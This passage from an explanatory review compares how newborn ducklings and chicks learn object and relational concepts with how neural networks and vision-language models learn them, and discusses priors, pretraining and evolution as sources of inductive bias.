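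The same result held for images. Richer networks needed fewer training patterns to learn to compare patterned squares like those of Kim and colleagues, and they stayed accurate as the images got larger. But the squares were always placed in the cells of a grid. On a grid three cells wide, two squares can be placed relative to each other in only 12 ways, so the network had far fewer arrangements to handle than in the earlier study.

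More richness did not always help. The richest network did worst on new categories when the task was to judge whether two photographs showed the same category. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that it had fitted individual photographs. A network can therefore miss the general rule if its features change too little, or if they change so much that they capture accidental details of a small training set.

Tong and Pehlevan suggest that pigeons, which need long training and remain sensitive to irrelevant details, may resemble lazy networks, and that people may resemble rich ones. This is speculation, since it is unclear how to measure richness in a living brain.

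### Large models trained on images and text

Most of the networks described so far were trained or tuned specifically to compare objects. Vision-language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini learn from huge collections of text and images, and users can give them a new task in a prompt. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such models match by object or by relation when they have to choose between the two, the kind of choice proposed earlier for ducklings.

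Each trial began with two example pictures and a made-up name for both. Each picture showed a row of objects, and its pattern was which objects matched in colour and in size. One example might show a small, a large and a small circle, and the other a small, a large and a small triangle. The model then chose which of two new pictures should get the same name. One had new objects in the same pattern, and the other reused objects from the examples but broke the pattern. Neither answer is strictly wrong, so the score measures a preference. Each model was given 729 trials, with the two choices shown in both orders to cancel out any tendency to choose the first picture.

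| Model | Chose the relation when answering directly | Chose the relation after reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-4, largest open version | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4, smallest open version | 26.3% | 83.6% |

The strongest models in the test followed the relation essentially every time after seeing two examples, with no change to their weights. Newer models have since replaced several of them. Models at this level may still have other limits, but they no longer have difficulty carrying simple patterns of sameness over to new objects.

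The models could also have chosen the picture with the right pattern from shape alone, because its objects all had one shape, like those in each example, while the other picture mixed shapes. When Minegishi and colleagues removed this cue and retested six models, no model's score changed by more than two percentage points.

The leading models did differ on a harder relation. The two examples had only their number of objects in common, such as three red squares and three blue triangles, and the model then had to choose between three green circles and five red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching number 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. A wrong choice could mean that a model picked the familiar objects over the matching number, or that it miscounted.

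Model size had a large effect within open model families. The share of relational choices rose steadily from the smallest Gemma-4 model to the largest. In the InternVL3 family, the two smallest models chose at random, the middle one mostly followed the objects (29% relational), and the largest always followed the relation. More objects in each picture also helped, presumably by making the pattern more obvious. One InternVL3 model chose the relation 10% of the time with two objects per picture and 83% with twenty.

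Small random changes to the colour and size of each object lowered the models' scores, even though a red object was still meant to count as red. Under the strongest changes, a large Gemma-4 model fell from about 100% to 92%, and a smaller one from about 75% to 50%. Real objects vary in the same way, so perfect scores on clean shapes probably overstate how reliable the models would be with photographs.

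The researchers compared each open model's internal descriptions of the four pictures, layer by layer, and found a sequence much like the two stages described by Lepori and colleagues. In the early layers, pictures with the same objects had similar descriptions. In models that chose the relation, this changed in the later layers, where pictures with the same pattern had similar descriptions. The change happened about 45% of the way through a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights and about 30% of the way through one with 9 billion. The smallest Qwen3.5 model never made this change, and it chose at random.

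A Gemma-4 model's relational choices depended mostly on a few attention heads. When the researchers switched off the three most important relational heads, the model's direct choices fell from 100% relational to 50%, which is chance. This also reduced its accuracy on ARC puzzles more than switching off three random heads did, so the model uses the relational heads for more than this one test.

With those three heads still turned off, the Gemma-4 model returned to 100% when it reasoned step by step. Written reasoning therefore gives a model a second way to detect the relation, probably by describing each picture in words and comparing the descriptions. Newborn birds can't do this, so it is fairer to compare ducklings with a model's direct answers.

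The study compared already trained models without varying their training data, so it cannot show how much of the preference for relations comes from model size, from images, or from text in which people constantly describe things as the same or different. Separating these would require training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of images and text, then giving each the same choice between object and relation.

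## Given the same experience, does a newborn chick learn more than a network?

Birds and networks usually differ in both what they have seen and how they learn, and either could explain a difference in their results. Justin Wood, Samantha Wood and their colleagues at Indiana University try to match what the two have seen. They raise chicks by controlled rearing, in which the experimenter controls everything an animal sees from the time it hatches. They then train networks in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the chick's chamber.

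The answer depends on what the network has to do. Networks trained on pictures from a copy of the chick's chamber learn features that let another program recognise the chick's object from new angles. Simulated animals that have to find and follow the object themselves have done far worse than chicks. These studies all cover recognising objects and tracking hidden ones, but not judging whether two objects are alike.

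### A week with one object

In an experiment published in 2013, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a white chamber with screens on two opposite walls. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and reuses its results from 35 chicks. During the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one about eight centimetres long, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. This exposure lasted about 400 times as long as the ducklings' time with their pair.

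During the second week, the chick had a 20-minute test every hour. One screen showed the familiar object from one of 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new. The other showed an unfamiliar object, always from the angles at which the chick had seen the familiar one. On most tests, the unfamiliar object therefore matched the chick's earlier views more closely, pixel by pixel, than the familiar object did, so a chick that simply compared images would have gone to the wrong screen.

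Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, report that 87% of the chicks still recognised their object across the new views. The chicks' experience in the first week was equally consistent with learning to follow similar pictures and learning to follow the object, so something in the chicks favoured the object over the picture.

### Using time instead of labels

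To make the digital twin, the researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and sent a simulated agent through it with a camera on its head. The agent moved to random places, facing the object as it went, and turned its head 30 degrees in each direction when it arrived. Pandey, Wood and Wood's 2023 study of whether vision transformers need more data than newborn animals used 80,000 of the camera's images for each of four rearing conditions, which combined two objects with two ranges of view, from the front or from the side.

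The pictures had no labels. Training instead pulled together the network's descriptions of pictures recorded within 300 milliseconds of each other, which means three in a row, and pushed apart its descriptions of pictures from other times. For one pair of neighbouring pictures, the standard loss (error score) of this kind is

L = −ln [ exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here zₜ is the list of numbers that represents picture t in the network, and zₜ₊₁ is the list for the next picture. The function s measures how similar two lists are, from −1 to 1. The sum covers the next picture and the pictures from other times that the network processes in the same batch. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

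Suppose τ is 0.5 and the batch contains two pictures from other times. If the network's description of picture t is equally similar to its descriptions of the next picture and the other two, the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If training raises the similarity to the next picture to 0.8, with the other two at 0.2 and 0, the fraction becomes 0.67 and the loss falls to 0.41. In a third of a second, usually little about an object changes except its angle or distance. The network therefore learns descriptions that stay similar as an object turns.

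The transformers came in four sizes, from one attention head and one layer to nine of each. Pandey and colleagues report that all four sizes beat chance in every rearing condition and did as well as the chicks or better. Convolutional networks trained on neighbouring views did moderately better than the transformers, perhaps because their design already reflects how images are laid out.

The researchers also varied the number of training pictures from none to 80,000. In the 2024 experiments, a ten-layer convolutional network improved with up to about 20,000 pictures, then levelled off. It learned from altered copies of single pictures rather than from neighbouring pictures. At ten pictures a second, 20,000 pictures amount to just over half an hour of vision. The 2023 study concluded that transformers need no more data than newborn visual systems.

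### What the network's score measures

That conclusion depends on how the researchers got an answer from the network. A chick answers by walking to a screen, but these networks only produce a numerical description of each picture. The researchers therefore froze each network and trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers, to identify the object. The classifier was trained on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of view and tested on the twelfth. Each chick had seen one object from one range and received no labels.

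In a stricter version, the classifier was trained on one range and tested on the other 11. The networks' scores fell but stayed above chance. Even then, the classifier was trained with labels for both objects.

Some of the 2024 results suggest that the labelled test is a poor measure of what a network learned from the chamber. The table gives the accuracy of three convolutional networks (chance is 50%).

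| Network | Trained on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | Neighbouring views | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | Altered copies of single pictures | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | Altered copies of single pictures | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The deepest network reached 76% with random weights, so its architecture and the labelled classifier account for most of its success. Networks trained on video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities had never seen the chick's object, yet they generally did about as well as networks trained in the copied chamber. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a bare room with one object supplies enough views to learn from. But the result with everyday video also means that a network can pass the labelled test with no memory of the object, whereas a chick has to remember which object it knows.

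The researchers therefore added a control without labels. They attached a decoder to each frozen network and trained it to redraw pictures of the familiar object from the network's output. A network counted as recognising the familiar object if its decoder redrew that object more accurately than the unfamiliar one. The convolutional network trained on neighbouring views passed, as did the transformers with one, three and six layers, but the nine-layer transformer did not (p = 0.15).

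This is a much fairer comparison, but the networks that passed did so narrowly. If the errors follow a bell curve, the reported statistics imply that a random picture of the familiar object had a lower error than a random picture of the unfamiliar one only 55–57% of the time. Averaging over many pictures would make a network's choice more reliable, and a chick also had 20 minutes to look. The control shows that labels are not essential, but not that the networks recognise objects as well as chicks do.

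The claim about data also depends on whether we count distinct views or learning steps. At ten pictures a second, the network's 80,000 pictures amount to about two hours of waking vision, far less than a chick gets in a week. But the network went through them 100 times in training, which makes 8 million learning steps. On the earlier estimate for newborn animals, a chick would take only about 3 million steps in its week.

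The experiment also did not measure how little experience a chick needs, because every chick had the full week. Chicks can imprint on an object in 15 minutes, although recognising it from 11 new ranges of view may take longer. To compare sample efficiency, an experimenter would have to shorten the exposure for both chicks and networks until each began to fail.

### Agents that have to find the object

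The researchers also programmed the agent in these experiments to face the object as it moved, so the networks did not have to learn where to look. A chick has to discover for itself that the object is worth looking at.

Pak and colleagues gave networks this harder task by putting them in simulated bodies that could turn and move forwards or backwards. They raised 312 of these agents, 26 for each combination of four rearing conditions and three learning methods. The agents earned reward for novelty, such as views they could not predict, but not for approaching the object.

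| Result | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of time near the object when the other screen was blank | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new views | 87% | 5% |

Another 21% of the agents tended to choose the unfamiliar object, whose pictures were more similar to those from training. Unlike the chicks, these agents had learned to choose by how similar the pictures were.

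The chicks also resembled one another far more than the agents did. Agents with the same design and surroundings, but different random starting weights, developed very different habits. A difference in inductive bias would produce this pattern, because a strong bias leads learners with slightly different starting points and experiences to the same result.

The agents' poor imprinting may have more to do with motivation than with vision. Imprinting is an attraction to something familiar, but these agents earned reward for novelty. The average time they spent near the object also ranged from 50% to 67%, depending on the learning method. Each agent's visual network had only two convolutional layers, so a larger network might have done better.

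In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) dealt with both problems by rewarding agents in proportion to how much of their view the object filled and trying larger visual networks. At least 26 of the 30 agents of each main design then learned to approach the object.

The new test required separating an object from its background. Thirty-five chicks each spent five days with one object turning in front of one background picture. They later recognised the object against new backgrounds and from new angles, which no type of agent could do. When both objects had the familiar background, or both had new ones, the basic agents chose between them at chance level.

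During training, the object and its background always appeared together, so following either one led to the same screen and the same reward. As with the two red spheres, more such experience could not show whether to follow the object or the background in new situations. The agents relied heavily on the background, while the chicks relied on the object.

Garimella and colleagues suggest that chicks use motion to pick out an object, because it moves separately from what is behind it. They gave some agents a simulated retina that responded only to changes in brightness, and others a short-term memory. Neither change solved the problem, nor did ten times as much training. Visual networks pretrained on large image collections, including DINOv2, did not help either, although some of their attention heads separated the object from the background. The researchers therefore suspect that the agents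 had useful features available but did not learn which ones to act on.

This may also explain why networks do well when they only process pictures and badly when they control a body. In the picture experiments, a labelled classifier picks out the useful features for the network, but an agent has to learn to do this itself. Garimella and colleagues tested a limited range of learning methods and have made the test public so that others can try newer ones.

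### Experience that does not change a chick

A strong bias can also stop an animal from learning something that is true of its surroundings. In the object permanence experiments mentioned earlier, Wood and colleagues raised eight chicks for four days with a virtual object that was never hidden. When the object later moved behind one of two virtual screens, all eight spent more time near that screen during the first minute. Seven also succeeded when a screen slid in front of the object and then moved to one side with the object still behind it.

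The researchers then raised four chicks with an object that always reappeared from behind the same screen it had disappeared behind. Four others saw an object that disappeared behind one screen and always reappeared from behind the other, as if it had teleported. Each chick saw thousands of these events, and the object's return was equally predictable in both groups. In later tests, all eight chicks searched near the screen where the object had disappeared.

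Wood and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias that opposing evidence does not change. A simpler explanation is that chicks go to where they last saw the object, which would produce the same behaviour in both groups. The sliding-screen test counts against this, because the object was last visible in the middle. But a chick could also pass that test by following whatever had covered the object.

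With four chicks per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the teleporting object. The bias also depends on some kinds of experience, because chicks raised with visibly jerky motion become worse at finding hidden objects. A network might learn the teleporting rule easily, since the rule is perfectly regular, but these experiments tested only chicks.

A network can also learn more than a chick from some kinds of experience. Wood and Wood (2024), in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, raised 12 chicks with a moving line drawing of an object and compared them with 11 that had seen the object with its surfaces. All 11 recognised their object from new angles. As a group, the chicks raised with line drawings were at chance after more than 100 hours of viewing, although four of the 12 did somewhat better. Two further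 experiments, one with the drawing turning through a full circle, had the same overall result.

*Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* (2024) reports a digital-twin version of this comparison. Like the chicks, transformers trained on neighbouring views learned to recognise normal objects but not line drawings. Convolutional networks trained the same way learned from both. The convolutional networks therefore learned more than the chicks on this task, which makes them a worse model of how chicks learn.

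### Bias in the eyes, the body and the egg

In 2013 Justin Wood concluded that newborn brains come with machinery for recognising objects from any angle. In 2024 Pandey and colleagues, including Wood, argued instead that a general ability to learn from how views change over time is enough. They call visual systems "space-time fitters", meaning that the systems gradually adjust their connections to fit the regularities in what they see, much as natural selection fits a species to its surroundings.

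Some of the evidence for this account is that the networks trained on neighbouring views tended to do badly on the same ranges of view as the chicks. All but the smallest transformer matched the average chick at least as closely as individual chicks did. But some views may be hard for any learner, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how similar the underlying processes are.

Later experiments show how much a general learner can depend on its environment. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, trained transformers in a copy of another chamber. In the original chamber, chicks had seen one rotating object with a different colour and shape on each face. The networks grouped new objects by colour before training, but afterwards all but the smallest grouped them by shape, as chicks do.

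When the researchers shuffled the order of the pictures, the transformers no longer learned to group by shape. When they removed the agent's head movements, or made it jump between places instead of travelling smoothly, most of the transformers became only partly sensitive to shape. Convolutional networks learned shape in every condition except the shuffled one. A built-in assumption about images can therefore replace some of the varied experience that a more general network needs.

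The training also helped the transformers rely less on colour. It randomly changed the colours of some pictures and turned others grey, while still requiring similar descriptions for neighbouring views. In a test with video from head-mounted cameras, transformers learned shape only if the training included one of these two changes.

The researchers then replaced the changes with an artificial retina that, like the human eye, detected colour mainly in a small central area. The larger transformers again learned shape. So evolution could supply a bias towards shape through the eye while the brain's way of learning stays general. However, the experiment used a model of the human eye and video recorded by people, so it does not show that a chick's eye has the same effect. The researchers also say their ingredients are sufficient for learning shape, not that they are necessary.

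Some of the preparation could happen before hatching. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of retinal waves, simulated with settings based on recordings from chicks. Early layers became sensitive to the angle of lines and later layers to shape. Each successive layer also responded to a larger area of the image. Neuroscientists find the same three features in newborn visual systems.

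The smooth movement of retinal waves seems to matter, because none of the three features developed when the researchers scrambled the order of the pictures. Scrambling does not change the colour information, so the waves' lack of colour, which might by itself make a network attend to shape, does not explain this result.

Pandey and colleagues conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that learning from the waves could produce this organisation, but it does not show that this happens in an embryo. They also did not test whether the trained transformers would go on to recognise objects better or learn from fewer views.

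In a March 2026 talk, *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood summarised the group's position, arguing that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when a flexible, general network is joined to a body suited to its task. The talk's abstract gives no figures, and the agents in the 2023 and 2024 experiments had bodies but still fell far short of chicks. Even if the claim is right, the learner as a whole would still have an inductive bias, because its body determines what reaches the network and in what order.

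### A digital twin for the ducklings

Nobody appears to have run the duckling same-different experiment on a digital twin, and success at recognising objects does not predict the outcome. A network has to treat different views as the same object to recognise it from a new angle, but it has to compare two things in one view to recognise a relation between new objects. The loss based on neighbouring views does not require this comparison. It trains the network to represent successive views similarly, whether they show two green spheres or a green sphere and a blue one, and a network could lower the loss by representing only colour, shape and position.

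The experiment would be fairly simple to build. Two virtual objects would circle an arena for 25 minutes while an agent recorded the training pictures. The objects should have surfaces, since line drawings work poorly for chicks. The researchers could not use a classifier trained on labelled "same" and "different" pairs, because the labels would teach the classifier the relation the network was supposed to learn.

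Researchers could instead use the decoder control and check which of two new pairs the decoder redraws more accurately. Matching objects may be easier to redraw whatever the network has learned, so half the networks would have to train on mismatched pairs, as half the ducklings did. If the networks had learned the relation, the advantage in accuracy for matching pairs over mismatched ones should be larger in networks trained on matching pairs. Training some of the networks on simulated retinal waves first would show whether such activity makes the relation easier to learn.

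## What does the comparison imply for the data and training AI needs?

In 2018 Ricci and colleagues wrote that newborn ducklings can learn the concept of sameness from a single example, while advanced neural networks could not apply it to new objects after hundreds of thousands of examples. They used the contrast to argue that networks need attention and a way of grouping features into objects. Others have drawn broader conclusions from newborn animals about how much data AI should need and what should be in place before training, but the duckling and the network differed in much more than the number of examples.

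| | Duckling | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | An evolved brain, and possibly an hour with other ducklings | Random weights |
| What counts as an example | A moving pair of objects, watched for 25 minutes | One still picture with a label |
| Different pairs in training | 1 | 66, made from 11 kinds of object |
| Task | Follow either of two new pairs | Answer "same" or "different" |
| Score | 68% of the birds that chose preferred the matching pair | About 90% accuracy on familiar objects, chance on the new one |
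| Transfer tested | New shapes in a familiar colour, or new colours in a familiar shape | A new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar shape |

The size of the gap between the duckling and the neural network depends on what counts as an example. If "hundreds of thousands" means 300,000 pictures and the duckling's whole exposure counts as one example, the gap is 300,000 to 1. If the duckling's exposure is counted at ten views a second, it had about 15,000 views of its pair, and the gap is 20 to 1. If each pair of objects counts as one example, the gap is 66 to 1.

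The scoring favours the duckling, because even a slight preference counts as a success. But that doesn't explain why the network failed. It did no better than guessing on the new object, so it would have failed by a looser standard too. Its transfer test was also arguably easier, because it had already seen the new object's colour and shape separately.

The biggest problem with the comparison is that the duckling and the network start from different states. A network with random weights has to learn everything from its training pictures, including what a duckling's brain inherits. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for training a network on labelled examples, because the training has to replace both evolution and individual learning. The 2018 comparison therefore counts only the last stage of the duckling's preparation but all of the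 network's.

Ricci and colleagues' comparison with people has the same problem, because the people had a lifetime of visual experience. On a puzzle with mirror-image shapes, people learned the rule from about six examples, while the best network was close to chance after a million.

A fairer comparison would either count the experience of the duckling's ancestors or give the network a comparable start. Researchers disagree about what that start should be and whether AI needs one.

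### The case for building priors in

Martinho-Truswell and Kacelnik, two of the researchers behind the duckling experiments, joined two specialists in chick behaviour to argue for built-in priors in *Priors in Animal and Artificial Intelligence* (Versace et al., 2018). They want machines that can cope with new tasks and environments about as well as animals do, and they take the evidence from precocial species to suggest that suitable priors, used to drive learning, can help.

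Chicks' early attraction to red, moving things is one such prior. It improves the data the chick learns from, although it does not identify the mother.

Zador argues more generally from how little time most animals have to learn. One network was trained on more than 10 million labelled examples to answer questions about pictures. A child would need about a year to get as many, even at one every three seconds, day and night. Many AI researchers concluded that animals must have a powerful way to learn without labels. Zador doubts that this kind of learning is enough, because humans are unusual in having so long to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt.

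Zador argues that genes provide a scaffold that learning fills in. For example, some cells in a rat's brain fire only when the rat is in a particular place. These cells form a map the first time a young rat explores outside its nest, so the readiness to form one is innate, but the rat has to learn what goes on the map. Zador recommends that engineers look for similar scaffolds in the wiring of networks. His main example of success is the convolutional network, whose design partly copies the visual system.

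This argument is strong for a learner that has little time, but weaker as advice to engineers, who can give a network far more data than any animal receives and would have to know which prior to build in. The relational bottleneck, one such prior, let networks learn sameness from very few examples but hurt their performance when the answer depended on which property matched.

Some developments since 2019 also count against the advice. Zador wrote that year that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and he doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough to match the intelligence of even simple animals. Networks have since become very good at language and reasoning, mostly through more data and computation in a fairly general architecture. His doubts hold up better for bodies and movement, because the simulated agents that had to find and follow an object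 did much worse than chicks.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, agrees that animals start with a great deal built in. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he cites a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He does not think engineers can repeat evolution, but they can pretrain a network to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet, which he calls "crappy evolution". In a post that MarketNews republished, he describes pretraining as one possible solution to the "cold start problem", the difficulty of learning anything useful from scratch.

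Karpathy says that during pretraining a network learns facts and, separately, develops internal procedures for recognising and continuing patterns. These procedures enable in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights.

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 9), followed by the number 6. A model that doubles the number and adds one, as in the pairs, outputs 13. Other rules also fit the three pairs but give different answers for 6, so the examples alone do not determine the answer. Pretraining has made the model more likely to use the simple rule, much as evolution may have made ducklings ready to notice how two objects are related.

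Researchers are still working out how this happens inside a network. Karpathy describes an experiment in which a network learned to continue straight lines from pairs of numbers like these. Its internal calculations resembled gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used in ordinary training. He suggests that large models may also run a small learning process, built in by training, when they process a prompt, but this has not been established.

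Few-shot learning of this kind already works for simple relations. After seeing two example pictures, the strongest vision-language models followed a relation instead of familiar objects. If we count only the examples given after preparation, these models need about as few as the ducklings do and are far more reliable.

The preparation itself takes a great deal of data, but many tasks can share it. Suppose a network needs m₀ examples to learn a task from scratch and m₁ after pretraining on P examples. For n tasks, learning from scratch takes n × m₀ examples in total, while pretraining takes P + n × m₁. Pretraining therefore uses less data overall when

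n > P / (m₀ − m₁)

CLIP was pretrained on 400 million pictures. If a task takes a million pictures to learn from scratch but only 6,400 after pretraining, pretraining saves data overall once the model is used for at least 403 tasks. These figures come from different experiments and only illustrate the calculation. Pretraining for a single task would use far more data than it saved, but a general model with millions of users handles so many tasks that each one's share of the pretraining data is tiny.

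Patel suggests that a model may also take in much more from its prompt than from its training text. Llama 3, an open language model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The version with 70 billion weights has only 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each of those tokens. When it processes a prompt, it stores about 320 kilobytes of temporary numbers per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the information in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory.

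This ratio compares how much is stored, not how much is learned. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, so it can carry at most about 17 bits, and only if every choice is equally likely. Most of the 320 kilobytes must therefore hold the results of the model's own calculations about the token and the text before it. Still, the difference in storage helps explain why a model can use a single example in its prompt but may hardly change when trained on the same example once.

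### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), objects both to hand-built priors and to treating language models as a starting point. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods that improve with more computation eventually overtake methods that depend on human knowledge. The essay became a common argument for scaling up.

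In September 2025 Sutton told Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that large language models, which many people regard as the best example of this lesson, fit it only partly. They use enormous amounts of computation but also depend on knowledge that people have written down. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, because experience does not run out as human text does.

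Patel asked why a system could not start as a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start with human knowledge become attached to it and lose to those who use more scalable methods. He also denied that a language model provides a useful prior. In his view, a prior should be an initial belief that can turn out to be right or wrong, and a model trained to imitate people has no goal by which to judge its output.

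Pretraining supplies an inductive bias, as the term is used here, because it changes how a network generalises from new examples. Sutton's objection is better understood as a doubt about whether that bias is the right one for acting in the world. The combination he distrusts, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, has been productive so far, and all the leading laboratories use it, according to Karpathy's post. This doesn't refute his prediction about which approach will eventually win.

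Sutton cites animals as evidence, telling Patel that squirrels do not go to school and that nature contains no supervised learning, because nobody gives an animal examples of the right action. In NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he similarly described interaction with the world as the way people and animals learn. He believes that researchers who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

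Karpathy answers that a squirrel does not start from nothing either. He told Patel that a single algorithm that learned everything from experience would be wonderful, but that it is "certainly not what animals do", because evolution comes first. The imprinting results support him on this point. They also fit badly with a theory based mainly on reward, since the ducklings received no labels or rewards for following the right pair. However, Sutton also counts learning to predict as a basic process in animals, and imprinting may depend on something like it.

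The bitter lesson is about which method performs best as computation grows, not which needs the least data. A method with a hand-built prior can therefore learn from far fewer examples and still be outperformed later by a general method. The general method's need for data hardly matters in a game or simulation, where experience is easy to generate, but it matters more for a robot that can break when it falls.

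Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, puts more weight on the data gap. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental (*Bluesky Thread*, 2025). He added that people know relatively little and rely on continual learning. He thought that an age of scaling had ended around 2025 and another age of research was beginning (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

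Inherited priors can explain only part of how efficiently people learn. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals to see and move, but almost no time to prepare people for algebra or programming. If people also learn these newer skills from relatively few examples, they must have effective general ways of learning or be able to reuse older abilities. Duckling imprinting is therefore a poor guide to how people learn such skills efficiently.

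### How far does the evolution analogy hold?

Pretraining resembles evolution in that both are long, resource-intensive processes that make later learning fast, but they differ in almost every detail of how they do this.

| | Evolution | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Genes, which carry rules for growing a brain | The network's weights |
| Most it can store | 6 × 10⁹ bits in the human genome | 1.1 × 10¹² bits in 70 billion weights of 16 bits each |
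| Signal | How many offspring an animal leaves | An error score for each token |
| What it passes on | Genes, but not what the animal learned | All the weights |
| What starts again | Each animal's knowledge of its mother and surroundings | Whatever the model picked up from its last prompt |

The maximum storage capacity of a 70-billion-weight model is nearly 190 times that of the human genome. This difference affects what evolution and training can pass on. The genome is too small to list a brain's connections or hold an encyclopaedia of facts, while a model's weights have room for both general procedures and very many specific details.

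Patel objected that evolution provides a way to find knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, because he suspects that models rely too much on what they remember. He would like to remove much of that memory and keep only a "cognitive core" of problem-solving procedures. Zador pointed out that networks that reuse weights from an earlier task typically inherit all or most of their connections, without the limit on genome size that may favour general rules in animals. The experiments with compressed networks gave only mixed support to the idea that such a limit helps.

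Evolution and pretraining also learn from different signals. An animal's whole life contributes little more to selection than its number of offspring, which depends heavily on luck. Pretraining measures an error trillions of times and uses it to calculate how each weight should change, so it is much more efficient than evolution per unit of experience. But its objective is narrower, because a model only has to predict text, while an animal has to find food, avoid predators and reproduce.

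*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares evolution's outer loop with training a network to play Pac-Man. The training produces a network that only plays the game, whereas evolution produced a brain that can learn. The analogy with evolution is therefore closest when a trained model can also learn, as with in-context learning.

In-context learning, however, is less permanent than an animal's learning. Chicks kept a preference for at least two days after 15 minutes with an object. A model that works out a relation from its prompt doesn't store it in its weights, so once the prompt is gone the model has to start over, unless a developer has saved notes and supplies them again.

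Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals of one generation may together take many billions of learning steps, but the results are lost when that generation dies. The next generation has to relearn whatever it cannot pick up from others. Engineers can copy a model's weights without loss and continue training from there, so they do not face the main constraint that makes a compact inherited bias so valuable to a duckling.

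So pretraining can provide some of the preparation for learning that evolution gives animals, but it does not produce the same result. The analogy justifies counting pretraining as part of a model's preparation, but it does not show that pretraining produces the biases that evolution would, or that a model pretrained on text will learn as efficiently as an animal in a new environment.

### Putting a chosen prior into a network

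A more direct test is to give a network a particular prior and measure how much less training data it needs. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, did this with artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule. One rule requires an A, then one or more Cs, then either an F or a B, so ACF and ACCB belong to the language but AF does not.

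The researchers started with a Bayesian model that builds rules from a small set of parts, such as "one or more copies of". It gives higher probability to rules with fewer parts, so its prior favours simple languages. They drew 25,000 languages from this prior and used them to tune a network's starting weights by meta-learning, using one language in each round.

The researchers compared the meta-trained network with one that had the same architecture but random starting weights. Across 56 test languages, the randomly initialized network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach a given score, while the meta-trained network came close to the Bayesian model. Changing the prior also changed which languages the network learned easily. When the researchers removed the rule for repetition from the prior, the resulting network did worse on languages that required repetition.

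Meta-training helped much less with real language. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 8.6 million words that English-speaking parents said to their children. They then measured each network's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The meta-trained network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75, an improvement of about 0.5%.

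A prior should help more when data are scarce, and in some cases it did. The preprint of the study, McCoy and Griffiths (2023), reports that the same large network improved by 3% when trained on half the text. The biggest gain came from a much smaller network trained on a thirty-second of the text, about 270,000 words. Its perplexity fell 11%, from 57.4 to 51.2. But large networks with very little text gained almost nothing. The researchers suspect that such networks need a certain amount of English to adapt a bias learned from strings of letters.

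Two later papers dispute what the method put into the network. Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, argue that it provides only good starting weights, whereas a real prior would keep influencing the learner throughout training. The original study trained each network on a new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued training for about 50 more passes, errors on unseen strings rose in many languages, which a Bayesian learner would normally avoid.

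They also tested a language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. The Bayesian model learned the rule for strings of any length. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network correctly predicted where strings with up to 38 As should end, but failed on longer ones. The original study's score did not show this failure because it covered only the 25 most frequent strings. Strings with more than 25 As have a total probability of about 0.004% in this language.

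The criticism shows that the network had not learned the rule exactly, but it still needed less data. After training on only ten strings, with at most four As, it predicted the ending correctly up to 51 As, far more than it could have memorised. An imperfect prior can therefore still produce useful generalisation.

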